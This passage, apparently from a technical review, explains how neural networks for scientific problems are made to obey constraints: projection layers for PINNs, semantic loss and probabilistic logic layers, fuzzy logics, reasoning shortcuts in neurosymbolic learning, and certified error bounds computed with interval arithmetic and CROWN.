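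They compared this projection with a plain PINN and a soft constraint, using five equations as tests. It reduced the conservation error by three to four orders of magnitude relative to the soft constraint. By the errors in their tables, the projected network's solutions were the most accurate of the three in 9 of 15 comparisons, although they report 11 in the text. For a pulse carried along a line, projection cut the relative error from 16% to 1% or less. For the two-dimensional version, it raised the error from 1.6% to between 8% and 24%, depending on which totals the layer conserved. The linear projection can't make a given set of grid values less accurate if $c$ is right, so at least with that projection, the error probably rose because training produced a worse network.

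Training also takes longer, because every step evaluates the network over the whole grid. It took 6.5 times as long on average for the one-dimensional problems and 33 times as long in two dimensions, where the time rose from 9.5 seconds to 314. The soft constraint slowed training by similar factors, 7.4 in one dimension and 28 in two.

### Rules about derivatives

Differential equations are harder to enforce than sums. A layer can change the value of a solution at one point, but the derivative there depends on the values at neighbouring points, which the layer is not correcting at the same time. Accurate values also don't ensure accurate derivatives. In *DAE-HardNet*, Golder, Roy and Hasan (2025) trained a plain network to predict the two roots of a quadratic equation from its coefficients. It explained 99.8% of the variation in one root, but its derivatives of that root were less accurate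 than a constant guess. KKT-Hardnet got both the values and the derivatives right, but in this case its two rules determine both roots, so the layer was solving the quadratic.

DAE-HardNet extends the approach to differential-algebraic equations, which mix derivatives with ordinary algebraic rules. It treats each derivative as an extra output $d$ and links it to the value $y$ by a Taylor approximation, in the simplest form

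$$y(x)\approx y(x+\Delta)-\Delta\,d,$$

where the raw network supplies $y(x+\Delta)$. The layer then looks for a $y$ close to the raw value, together with a $d$, such that the governing equation and this link both hold. That is an algebraic problem, and Newton's method solves it as before. The training loss adds a penalty for the difference between $d$ and the network's actual derivative. Golder and colleagues recommend a $\Delta$ between 0.001 and 0.1, since a larger one makes the approximation cruder and a smaller one can make the equations numerically unstable.

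The hard constraint applies to the pair $(y,d)$, and only the soft penalty ties $d$ to the real slope. For the equation $y'=-y$, the layer might return the value 0.5 and the derivative −0.5, which satisfy the equation, while the curve through the returned values has a slope of −0.3. The reported violations are computed from $d$, so they can be tiny even when the real slopes are wrong. In one test on a pair of differential equations with 1,000 data points, the violation on validation data was $9\times10^{-7}$ and the mean squared gap between $d$ and the network's derivative was 0.0003. With 100 points, the violation was still $8\times10^{-7}$, but the gap was 6.1. Checking whether the returned function solves the equation therefore requires computing the residual from the function's own derivatives.

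The projection layer is the slowest part of DAE-HardNet, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. In a predator–prey model, Golder and colleagues found that after training the layer changed the outputs by only about $10^{-6}$, and they suggest leaving it out when making predictions. The network would then be as fast as an ordinary PINN, but its outputs would no longer be guaranteed to satisfy the constraints and could violate them by a large amount on inputs unlike the training data.

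## Logic layers for predictions made of discrete labels and structures

Many scientific predictions are lists of yes/no answers connected by logical rules. A model might predict which of several hundred functions a gene has, where a gene with a narrow function must also have every broader function that includes it. A network usually outputs a probability for each answer, and rounding each one separately to yes or no can break the rules. This can happen even when a projection layer makes the probabilities satisfy an equation. If exactly one of three labels must hold, the layer can make their probabilities sum to 1, but 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 all round to no. Logic layers instead work with whole combinations of answers.

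### Adding up the probability of valid answers

Suppose a network gives the labels a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and exactly one of them must be true. Thresholding at 0.5 picks both a and b, which breaks the rule. If we treat the labels as independent, each of the eight possible combinations has a probability, and three of the eight satisfy the rule:

| Combination | Probability | Share of the valid total |
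|---|---|---|
| a only | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144 | 0.37 |
| b only | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224 | 0.57 |
| c only | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024 | 0.06 |

The valid combinations have a total probability, or satisfying mass, of 0.392. The other 0.608 falls on combinations that break the rule. These include the most probable combination, a and b together, which has a probability of 0.336.

Logicians call an assignment that makes a formula true a model of it, so this sum is known as weighted model counting. For a rule $\alpha$ and probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it is

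$$W(\alpha,p)=\sum_{y\models\alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,y_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,y_i=0}(1-p_i),$$

where $y\models\alpha$ means that the assignment $y$ satisfies the rule.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use the sum as a soft constraint. Their semantic loss is $-\ln W$, which is about 0.94 here and falls to zero when all the probability is on valid combinations. Training multiplies it by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss. In the example, the derivatives of $W$ with respect to the three probabilities are −0.38, −0.24 and −0.34, so the penalty at first lowers all three, with the probability of a falling fastest. Once that probability is low enough, the penalty raises the probability of b. The rule does not determine which label is correct, so if the answer is a, the penalty pushes the wrong way and only labelled examples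 can correct it.

A conditioned output layer uses the same sum to impose a hard constraint. It assigns every invalid combination a probability of zero and divides the remaining probabilities by the satisfying mass, which gives the last column of the table. The layer then returns the most probable valid combination, here b alone. It must choose a whole combination because rounding each conditioned probability separately could break the rule again.

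### Valid answers and right answers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) built such a layer in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. It computes

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,\mathbb 1[y\models\alpha]}{\sum_{y'\models\alpha}q(y'\mid x)},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 for valid combinations and 0 for the others. The distribution $q$ comes from the network and need not treat the labels as independent. This lets the layer learn, for instance, that two labels usually occur together.

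They compared it with a plain network and with semantic loss on three tasks: finding the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid with missing links, predicting how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, and finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 12-by-12 map from the computer game Warcraft II.

| Task | Valid: plain / penalty / layer | Exactly right: plain / penalty / layer |
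|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% / 75.2% / 100% | 5.6% / 28.5% / 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% / 69.8% / 100% | 1.0% / 15.0% / 20.8% |
| Warcraft route | 56.9% / 61.2% / 100% | 55.0% / 59.4% / 78.2% |

The plain network got 86% of individual links in the grid right, but only 7% of its outputs were paths. Semantic loss helped greatly but left a quarter of the outputs invalid, compared with 30% in Xu and colleagues' original run. The layer produced no invalid outputs, as its construction guarantees, but more than 60% of its grid paths were still wrong. On the Warcraft maps, many of the wrong routes had a total travel weight nearly as low as the best route's, so a valid but wrong answer may still be useful.

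Semantic loss doesn't need labels. When Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images, applying the exactly-one rule to the unlabelled images raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A standard penalty for indecisive predictions reached 96.3%, so most of this gain doesn't depend on the logic.

### Gene functions

Functional genomics gives a scientific test of the layer. Each label is a class in a hierarchy, and the rule is that a narrower class implies any broader class that contains it. If the network gives the narrow class a probability of 0.5 and the broad one 0.4, the forbidden combination of narrow without broad has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Excluding it changes the probabilities to 0.29 for the narrow class and 0.57 for the broad one, so they are now consistent with the rule.

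Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on eight such datasets against HMCNN, a network that enforces hierarchies by a different method. Both satisfy the hierarchy in every prediction, so the comparison measures only accuracy. The layer correctly predicted a gene's full set of labels more often than HMCNN on seven datasets and about equally often on the other. The largest gain was from 5.2% to 8.0% of genes.

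The layer's exact-match rate ranged from 1.9% to 8.0%, so at least 92% of its predictions satisfied every rule but had at least one wrong label. It got about 97–98% of individual labels right, slightly less than HMCNN, but a high share is easy to reach because nearly all the labels for any one gene are "no". Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difficulty of such tasks to few training examples and many classes. On an easier hierarchy, of microalgae, the layer's exact-match rate was 58.7%, compared with 48.2% for HMCNN.

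### Compiling a rule into a circuit

With 100 labels there are $2^{100}$ combinations, too many to list. The exactly-one rule doesn't require a list, though. A program can take the labels in order and keep two running numbers, the probability that no label so far is true and the probability that exactly one is:

- after a: none 0.4, one 0.6
- after b: none 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, one 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46
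- after c: one 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.392

This calculation takes a few additions and multiplications per label. These operations form a circuit that depends only on the rule, so the same circuit works for any probabilities. Compilation builds the circuit by rewriting the rule's formula, then replacing each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition.

The formula must be rewritten because replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication gives wrong probabilities for most formulas. For example, "a or b or c" would give 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.5, which is not a probability. The alternatives under each "or" must be mutually exclusive (determinism), and the parts under each "and" must share no labels (decomposability). Without decomposability, "a and a" would have a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.6. In a circuit with both properties, a forward pass computes the probability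 that the formula is satisfied and a backward pass computes its derivatives for training, each in time proportional to the circuit's size.

Each rule is compiled only once, but compilation can take a great deal of computation, and the circuit can be exponentially large. Some hard cases are unavoidable. If every probability is one half, the satisfying mass equals the number of valid combinations divided by $2^n$, so computing it means counting them. This problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has any valid combination, and no known method is fast for every formula. Rules whose labels interact in a nearly tree-like pattern compile efficiently. How efficiently other rules compile depends on how much structure the compiler can share. For the pathfinding rules, Ahmed and colleagues say that a format listing every allowed case would need trillions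 of clauses, but they could compile the rules into circuits.

Their layer computes probabilities in time proportional to the product of two circuit sizes, one for the rule and one for $q$. To find the exact most probable valid combination, $q$ must also be deterministic, which a more expressive $q$ may not be. In that case they replace sums with maxima, which gives an answer that still satisfies the rule but may not be the most probable valid one.

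Rejection sampling and approximate counting only estimate the layer's probabilities and training signal. Rejection sampling draws random combinations and discards the invalid ones, so if one draw in a million is valid, it needs about a million draws to find each valid combination. Some approximate counting programs guarantee, with a chosen probability, that their result is within a chosen factor of the true count. Semantic loss uses the circuit only during training, which saves computation afterwards but guarantees nothing about new predictions.

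### Fuzzy and quantitative logics

Fuzzy logic avoids the counting by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and computing the degree of a formula directly from its parts. In product logic, "x and y" is $xy$, "not x" is $1-x$, and "x or y" is $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. The calculation is quick for any formula, but logically equivalent formulas can get different degrees. In the example, the exactly-one rule gets 0.397 when written as "at least one, and no two together" and 0.352 when written as "a only, or b only, or c only". The satisfying mass is 0.392 for both.

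When Xu and colleagues tried to build a fuzzy baseline for their digit experiment, one encoding of the exactly-one rule always gave the value 1 and another stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither helped training. They also prove that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a list of natural axioms, including that equivalent formulas have equal loss. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that for some rules, the best fuzzy score belongs to a point that isn't a valid yes/no answer.

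Gödel logic uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". Both ways of writing the example then give 0.4, but this number depends only on a, so b and c get no training signal. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation on two real numbers can respond to both inputs everywhere, be associative, and also make "x and x" equal to x.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) give up the last property in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. Their logic, QLL, uses the whole real line, with lower numbers meaning "more true" and zero or below counting as satisfied. It defines

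$$x\text{ and }y=\tfrac1p\ln(e^{px}+e^{py}),\qquad x\text{ or }y=-\tfrac1p\ln(e^{-px}+e^{-py}).$$

As $p$ grows, these approach the maximum and the minimum. For finite $p$, every part of a formula affects the result, and the most violated part of an "and" has the most influence.

Because of the softening, a good score doesn't prove that a statement is true. With $p=5$, two statements that are each false by 0.1 combine under "or" to about −0.04, which counts as satisfied. The score matches truth exactly only in the limit of infinite $p$, so Flinkow and colleagues checked their trained networks with Marabou, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region.

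In one test, a digit classifier's answer had to stay correct when every pixel could change by up to 0.2. For networks trained with each of four fuzzy logics, a gradient-based search failed to find a counterexample in 92–95% of attempts. The verifier Marabou proved the property for none of the sampled images and left at most 0.5% undecided on average, so almost all of them had counterexamples that the search had missed. The search probably missed them because it follows the gradient of the fuzzy score, which vanishes where the rule already holds. For networks trained with QLL, Marabou proved the property for 46% of images, though the figure varied widely between training runs.

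QLL also did best on a rule that separates clothing from footwear. The rule held for 87% of images in the detailed results (the paper's introduction gives 97%), compared with 31% for the next-best logic. QLL reached only 15% on a rule about dice, which requires exactly one of each pair of opposite faces to be visible. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative.

### Logic over real numbers

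Some rules combine logic with quantities. Suppose a substance has two phases, and a measured property $y$ lies between 0 and 1 in one phase and between 2 and 3 in the other. The rule is

$$(0\le y\le1)\ \text{or}\ (2\le y\le3).$$

The allowed set has a gap, so it isn't convex, and projection can increase the error, as it can for the spring's energy rule. If the true value is 1 and the network predicts 1.6, projection returns 2, which raises the error from 0.6 to 1.

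*DisjunctiveNet* (2026) proves that any rule combining linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" describes a finite union of regions with flat sides, and develops a projection layer for such unions. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which corrects one variable at a time. Before training, the layer eliminates the variables from last to first to find which values of the earlier ones leave valid values for the later ones. For each prediction, it then goes through the variables in order, keeping valid values and moving invalid ones to the nearest valid boundary.

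The result satisfies the rules but depends on the order in which the layer corrects the variables. For the rules $y_1+y_2\le1$ and $y_2\ge0$, the prediction (1.4, 0.3) becomes (1, 0) if the layer corrects $y_1$ first and (0.7, 0.3) if it corrects $y_2$ first.

Neither method gives probabilities. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, extend the conditioned layer to real numbers, where the sum over valid combinations becomes an integral over the valid region. This is called weighted model integration. In their layer, PAL, the network supplies the coefficients of a polynomial density, which the layer sets to zero outside the region and divides by its integral inside. For the two-phase rule and the density $\lambda_0+\lambda_1y^2$, the integral is

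$$\lambda_0\int 1\,dy+\lambda_1\int y^2\,dy=2\lambda_0+\tfrac{20}{3}\lambda_1 .$$

The numbers 2 and 20/3 depend only on the rule, so PAL computes them once, before training, and reuses them for every input. In several dimensions, it splits the region into convex pieces, then splits those into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A standard formula integrates polynomials exactly on each of these. PAL uses sums of squared polynomials so that the density is never negative.

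Exact integration is #P-hard in general. The computation required grows with the number of variables, the number of pieces and the degree of the polynomial. An earlier system, DeepSeaProbLog, estimates the integral by sampling instead. Kurscheidt and colleagues object that sampling requires relaxing the rules and making a new estimate for every input, and that it produces noisy gradients.

### Rules and uncertainty in materials science

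Predictions that always satisfy a rule can still come with the wrong confidence. *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Alam, Uddin and Pasha, 2026) presents CANUF, a system that is meant to correct both rule violations and wrong confidence. It starts with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights have a probability distribution, so it produces a range of predictions. A projection layer moves each prediction into the region the rules allow. CANUF then increases the stated variance by half the squared distance of the move, because a large correction suggests that the network is unreliable for that input.

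They tested it on the formation energies of about 146,000 materials, the energy gaps of about 134,000 small molecules, and climate simulations. The table gives their results for the materials. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy.

| Method | Predictions that satisfy all hard rules | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network alone | 77.2% | 0.068 |
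| PAL | 100% | 0.094 |
| CANUF | 99.2% | 0.044 |

The calibration error fell by about 35% relative to the Bayesian network, and by similar amounts for the molecules and the climate data. PAL satisfied every rule but had the worst calibration of the seven methods compared.

These figures warrant caution. About one prediction in 125 breaks a rule the paper calls hard. Alam and colleagues attribute these violations to the solver's numerical precision, but CANUF also replaces nonlinear rules with linear approximations, which could also cause violations. The materials network predicts only formation energy, yet the paper reports how often its outputs obey rules on charge, density and band gap.

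CANUF also extracts rules automatically from the scientific literature, with a precision of 91.4%, so about one extracted rule in twelve is wrong.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In the examples so far, the rules apply to outputs that are labelled in the training data, but rules often apply to intermediate concepts that nobody has labelled. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, handles these concepts by weighted model counting. The network assigns a probability $p(c\mid x)$ to each possible concept $c$ in an input $x$, and the probability of a label $y$ is the sum of $p(c\mid x)$ over all $c$ from which the rules derive $y$. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct labels.

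A network can predict the right labels while misreading its inputs, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues give an example with images of handwritten digits, where the label is the sum of two digits and the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 misreads every digit, but it still obeys the rules of addition and has a perfect training score, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

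More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Suppose an image shows two bits and the label records whether they differ. The pairs 00 and 11 have one label, and 01 and 10 have the other. A network that reads the whole image at once can read each of the four images as either pair with the right label, so there are $2^4=16$ ways to predict every label correctly. Only one of them reads all the bits correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts that remain even if the training data include every pair. If the network has to read each bit separately, with the same weights for both, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

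According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training loss, and the set of functions that the network can learn. They also set out conditions under which accurate labels imply correct concepts. The input must determine the concepts, the concepts must determine the label, and the logic layer must not become more confident in a label when it mixes concepts that lead to different labels. If these conditions hold and no shortcut maps each combination of concepts to a single wrong one, a network that fits unlimited data as well as possible has learned the right concepts.

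For finite data, a bound by Wang and colleagues covers networks that process $k$ similar objects separately. It requires that $k$ copies of one concept never give the same label as $k$ copies of another. Sums meet this condition because two 3s and two 4s have different totals, but the two-bit rule does not, since 00 and 11 have the same label. When the condition holds, the concept error is at most of the order of the label error to the power $1/k$. For two digits, a label error of 1% therefore limits the concept error only to roughly 10%.

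A network can also satisfy a rule trivially. For example, it can satisfy "P implies Q" by always predicting that P is false, without learning to predict Q (*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, 2026). The risk is greatest when the rules supply most of the training signal.

Shortcuts matter when someone reads the concepts as an explanation or uses them with new rules. They don't affect labels on data like the training data, or the guarantee that labels follow from the predicted concepts. In Marconato and colleagues' driving example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and a network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. If the same network then controls an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it can mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving. Formal verification has the same weakness,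 because a proof that the car stops for every pedestrian covers only what the network recognises as a pedestrian.

Users can look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss estimates the number of possible shortcuts by framing the task as a model-counting problem, assuming that the network processes each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies whether a set of rules permits any shortcuts at all, and how much computation it takes to find out.

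The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the worst case this requires examples of every combination, and it did not remove all shortcuts on real driving images. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer labels because it ties each concept to a few typical examples and classifies new inputs by their similarity to them. The paper reports significantly better concepts on driving images and synthetic tasks, but Marconato and colleagues list the driving task as one where such prototypes don't prevent every shortcut.

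Better-chosen training data can also rule out wrong readings. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the two sums above leaves only the correct reading, because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the value of 5, and the other sums fix 3, 4 and 2 in turn. Another option is to add a second task on the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest predicting the product as well as the sum. They write that this leaves only the correct reading of the original two examples, but a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right.

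Remedies without extra labels take less effort but are less reliable. Training the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts prevents it from merging two digits into one, but not from swapping them. Processing each object separately removes many shortcuts, as the two-bit example shows, but requires a way to isolate the objects.

If shortcuts remain, the network is often very confident about the concepts they affect, when it should be uncertain. Part of the cause is the independence assumption behind the simple form of weighted model counting, which *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) also uses. If the label shows only that two bits differ, the network should give 01 and 10 a probability of one half each. Independent bits can't express this, because giving each bit a one-half chance of being 1 also puts half of the total probability on 00 and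 11. To fit the label, the network has to put all the probability on either 01 or 10.

Training several networks separately can expose the ambiguity. If they all predict the labels perfectly but disagree about the concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the networks may all have learned the same one.

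## Bounding the error of a trained network over a whole region

Output layers and logic layers make predictions obey rules, but they don't limit how far a prediction is from the true solution. Proving such a limit for a PINN requires bounding the residual over a whole region, then using the equation's stability to turn the residual bound into an error bound.

Both steps happen after training, because theory can't predict how well training will go. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, point out that theorems about the best possible network don't apply to the one an optimiser returns, and that for some training problems no algorithm can reliably find the best one. Once trained, the network is a fixed formula with known weights, so a program can analyse it like any other formula.

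### Pushing ranges through the weights

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 1], then x − y lies in [−1, 2], because the smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 and the largest is 2 − 0. A network consists of additions, multiplications by weights and activation functions, so a program can carry a range of inputs through it layer by layer. The final range contains every output the network can give for those inputs.

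A small example is the network relu(x) − relu(x − 1), where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For x in [0, 2], the first term lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The computed range contains the true range but is three times as wide, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and so allows x to be 0 in one term and 2 in the other.

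Splitting the input range tightens the bound. On [0, 1] the second term is always 0, so the difference lies in [0, 1]. On [1, 2] the first term lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so the difference lies in [0, 2]. Together the halves give [0, 2]. With pieces of width $h$, where $1/h$ is a whole number, the result is $[0,\,1+h]$, so halving the width halves the excess over the true maximum of 1.

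CROWN, a widely used verification method, keeps track of how each term depends on x by bounding each activation function with straight lines. On [0, 2], relu(x) is simply x. In the second term, $z=x-1$ ranges from −1 to 1, where relu(z) is at least $z$ and at most $(z+1)/2$. The output is therefore at most $x-(x-1)=1$ and at least $x-x/2=x/2$, which is never negative. This gives the exact range without splitting, but only with a good choice of lines. With 0 as the lower line for relu(z), the upper bound would be 2 again. A later version, α,β-CROWN, optimises the lines and splits the problem into cases.

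Rounding can invalidate any of these bounds, since a computed endpoint may fall slightly inside the true one. To prevent this, a rigorous program rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic provides both rounding modes.

### Bounding derivatives and residuals

The residual of a differential equation contains the network's derivatives. The chain rule expresses these as sums and products of weights and derivatives of the activation function, so a program can bound them in the same way. The bounds tend to get looser as the order of the derivative rises. For $\tanh x$ on [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the value, [0, 0.76], and of the first derivative $1-\tanh^2x$, [0.42, 1]. The second derivative is $-2\tanh x\,(1-\tanh^2x)$, and multiplying the ranges of its factors gives [−1.52, 0]. The true range is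 [−0.77, 0], half as wide.

Residuals are also hard to bound because their terms nearly cancel when the solution is good. For example, the equation $u'=-u$ with $u(0)=1$ has the approximate solution $\hat u=1-t+t^2/2$ for $t$ between 0 and 0.5, which stands in here for a trained network. Its residual $\hat u'+\hat u$ equals $t^2/2$, which is at most 0.125. Interval arithmetic bounds $\hat u'$ by [−1, −0.5] and $\hat u$ by [0.5, 1.125], which gives [−0.5, 0.625] for the residual. Splitting the time interval into 100 equal pieces shrinks this range to [−0.005, 0.13]. The excess on each side is exactly the width of a piece, so the program needs more pieces to certify a smaller residual.

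CROWN and similar programs originally bounded only a network's outputs, mostly to check whether small changes to an input could change a classifier's answer. In 2024, Eiras and colleagues extended the method to derivatives with ∂-CROWN, which bounds a PINN's largest residual over a continuous region.

### From the residual to the error

Suppose the true solution satisfies $u'=\lambda u$, and the network starts at the right value and satisfies $\hat u'=\lambda\hat u+r$ with $|r|\le\varepsilon$. Subtracting the equations shows that the error $E=\hat u-u$ satisfies $E'=\lambda E+r$ with $E(0)=0$. The solution is

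$$E(t)=\int_0^t e^{\lambda(t-s)}\,r(s)\,ds,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |E(t)|\le\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\lambda t}-1}{\lambda}.$$

The residual at time $s$ slightly perturbs the solution, and this perturbation then shrinks or grows under the equation's dynamics until time $t$.

For $u'=-u$, the error bound is $\varepsilon(1-e^{-t})$, which never exceeds $\varepsilon$ because earlier errors decay. For the candidate above, the certified residual of 0.13 gives a bound of 0.051 at $t=0.5$, where the actual error is 0.018.

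For $u'=u$, the error bound is $\varepsilon(e^t-1)$, which at $t=10$ is about 22,000 times $\varepsilon$. To guarantee an error below 0.01 at that time, a user has to certify a residual below $4.5\times10^{-7}$. A better analysis cannot remove this factor, because the error can reach the bound. If the true solution is zero, for example, the function $\hat u=\varepsilon(e^t-1)$ has the correct initial value, a residual of exactly $\varepsilon$ and an error equal to the bound. If the true solution starts at 1, it also grows about 22,000-fold, so the relative error stays near $\varepsilon$.

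Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, extend this formula to systems $x'=f(t,x)$. In place of $\lambda$ they use a constant $\mu$ for which

$$(f(t,x)-f(t,y))\cdot(x-y)\le\mu\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 .$$

The constant $\mu$ measures how fast two nearby solutions can move apart, and it is negative if they always approach each other. Earlier work used the Lipschitz constant $L$, which measures how strongly $f$ responds to a change in $x$ in any direction. For $u'=-u$, $\mu$ is −1 but $L$ is 1, so a bound based on $L$ treats decay as growth. For the spring in the background section, $\mu$ is 0, which gives the bound used there, $t$ times the largest residual. At $t=10$, that bound is 10 times the largest residual, while a bound using $L=1$ would be about 22,000 times the largest residual.

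The difference was large in all three of their tests:

| Test system | Actual error at the end | Bound from $\mu$ | Bound from $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with rotation, 2 variables | 0.039 | 0.060 | 22.7 |
| Fast and slow decay, 96 variables | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | $6.5\times10^{-5}$ | too large to plot |
| Growing oscillation, 2 variables | 0.00057 | 0.023 | $5.7\times10^7$ |

Even with $\mu$, the bound for the 96-variable system is over 5,000 times the actual error, though it is still small enough to be useful.

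Huseynov and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the error. For growth with rotation, the lower bound was 0.033, so the upper bound of 0.060 is less than twice the actual error. The lower bound relies on a known initial error, which the equation carries forward. If there is no initial error, the basic lower bound is zero. For linear systems, they can still get a useful lower bound by using the residual's direction as well as its size. In the 96-variable test, this bound was about two thirds of the actual error.

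For nonlinear systems, $\mu$ usually holds only in a limited region, and both the prediction and the unknown true solution have to stay inside it. The error bound can help to establish this, because the true solution can't have left the region as long as every point whose distance from the prediction is within the bound lies inside it.

The upper bound can also guide training. For the growing oscillation, Huseynov and colleagues continued training one network in three ways. The final error was 0.0044 with ordinary training, 0.00057 when the loss included the bound from $\mu$, and 0.0098 when it included the bound from $L$ instead.

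### Certified errors for partial differential equations

PDEs need their own stability results. Poisson's equation, $\Delta u=f$, describes for example a steady temperature field with heat sources. Suppose a network's residual on the unit square is at most $R$ and its error on the boundary at most $b$. The function

$$w=b+\tfrac12R\,x(1-x)$$

satisfies $\Delta w=-R$ and is at least as large as the error on the boundary. The maximum principle, a standard theorem about such equations, then implies that $w$ is at least as large as the error everywhere inside. Since $x(1-x)/2$ is at most 1/8, the error is at most $b+R/8$.

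Mukherjee and colleagues certified a residual of 0.0321 and a boundary error of 0.0000174 for a network that solves this equation. With these values, the formula gives an error bound of 0.0040, the same as the bound they report. They applied the same procedure to other equations, using a stability result for each. For the PDEs they used auto_LiRPA, a program based on CROWN. The table gives the total time to certify the residual, boundary and starting errors. The error measure differs between rows.

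| Equation | Certified error bound | Error against a reference solution | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two space dimensions | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 45 min |
| Heat, one space dimension | 0.0035 | 0.0027 | 35 min |
| Wave, one space dimension | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 37 min |
| Allen–Cahn (nonlinear), one space dimension | 0.041 | 0.022 | 50 min |

The bounds are between 1.3 and 2.3 times the measured errors, which is tight for a worst-case guarantee. The time is harder to justify, since a conventional solver handles problems of this size in seconds or less. Most of these networks were also easy to analyse because they were extreme learning machines, which have random hidden weights and fit only the output weights, by least squares. The exception was the network for the Allen–Cahn equation, which was a PINN.

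The bounds were much looser for the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system whose motion becomes more abrupt as a parameter increases. With the parameter at 1, the bounds for the two variables were about 0.017 after one unit of time, compared with a measured error of 0.0003. With the parameter at 5, the larger bound was 0.23, about 190 times the measured error.

Sampling the network at many points and using a bound on its slope to cover the gaps would take less computation. Mukherjee and colleagues' figures suggest why this works badly with a crude slope bound. For one network that solves a three-dimensional heat equation, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a slope bound of 5,357. This would allow the output to change by 54 between points 0.01 apart, even though the true solution never exceeds 1 and the network's largest measured error was below $10^{-6}$.

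### Enclosing a solution from above and below

Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, avoid a separate stability constant by training networks to be the bounds. For an equation $u'=f(t,u)$ with $u(0)=a$, they look for an upper curve $\overline u$ with

$$\overline u'\ge f(t,\overline u),\qquad \overline u(0)\ge a,$$

and a lower curve that satisfies the reverse inequalities. If the true solution ever reached the upper curve, the two would have the same value at that moment. The upper curve would then be rising at least as fast as the solution, so the solution couldn't cross it. Tanaka and Yatabe prove that a true solution exists between the two curves.

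Tanaka and Yatabe's method first trains an ordinary PINN. Two further networks then learn how much to subtract from its output to get the lower curve and how much to add to get the upper curve, with a final layer that keeps each gap below a chosen tolerance. The training loss penalises the largest violation of the inequalities at the sampled points. They smooth this loss so that points that only just satisfy an inequality also count, which gives the curves some margin between samples. Without this smoothing, they could not obtain valid curves.

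The checking program divides the time interval into about 100 pieces and uses interval arithmetic to bound each curve's residual on each piece. If the whole range has the right sign, the piece passes. If the whole range has the wrong sign, the program rejects the curve. Otherwise, it splits the piece and tries again, up to a set depth.

Tanaka and Yatabe tested the method on the logistic equation for population growth, with a solution that rises from 0.5 to nearly 2. After 300 passes through the training data, the check succeeded in at least 98% of runs for a tolerance of 1/64. For 1/128 it succeeded in 13–25% of runs, depending on the number of layers, and for 1/256 it never succeeded. So the method could reliably prove that the error was within around 1% of the solution's size. Training took between 3 and 20 minutes on an ordinary processor, and the interval check took a few seconds.

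The check was needed even for this simple equation, because many of the PINNs converged to a completely wrong solution with standard training. The share of acceptable solutions rose to almost 100% when training penalized solutions near which small disturbances grow on average.

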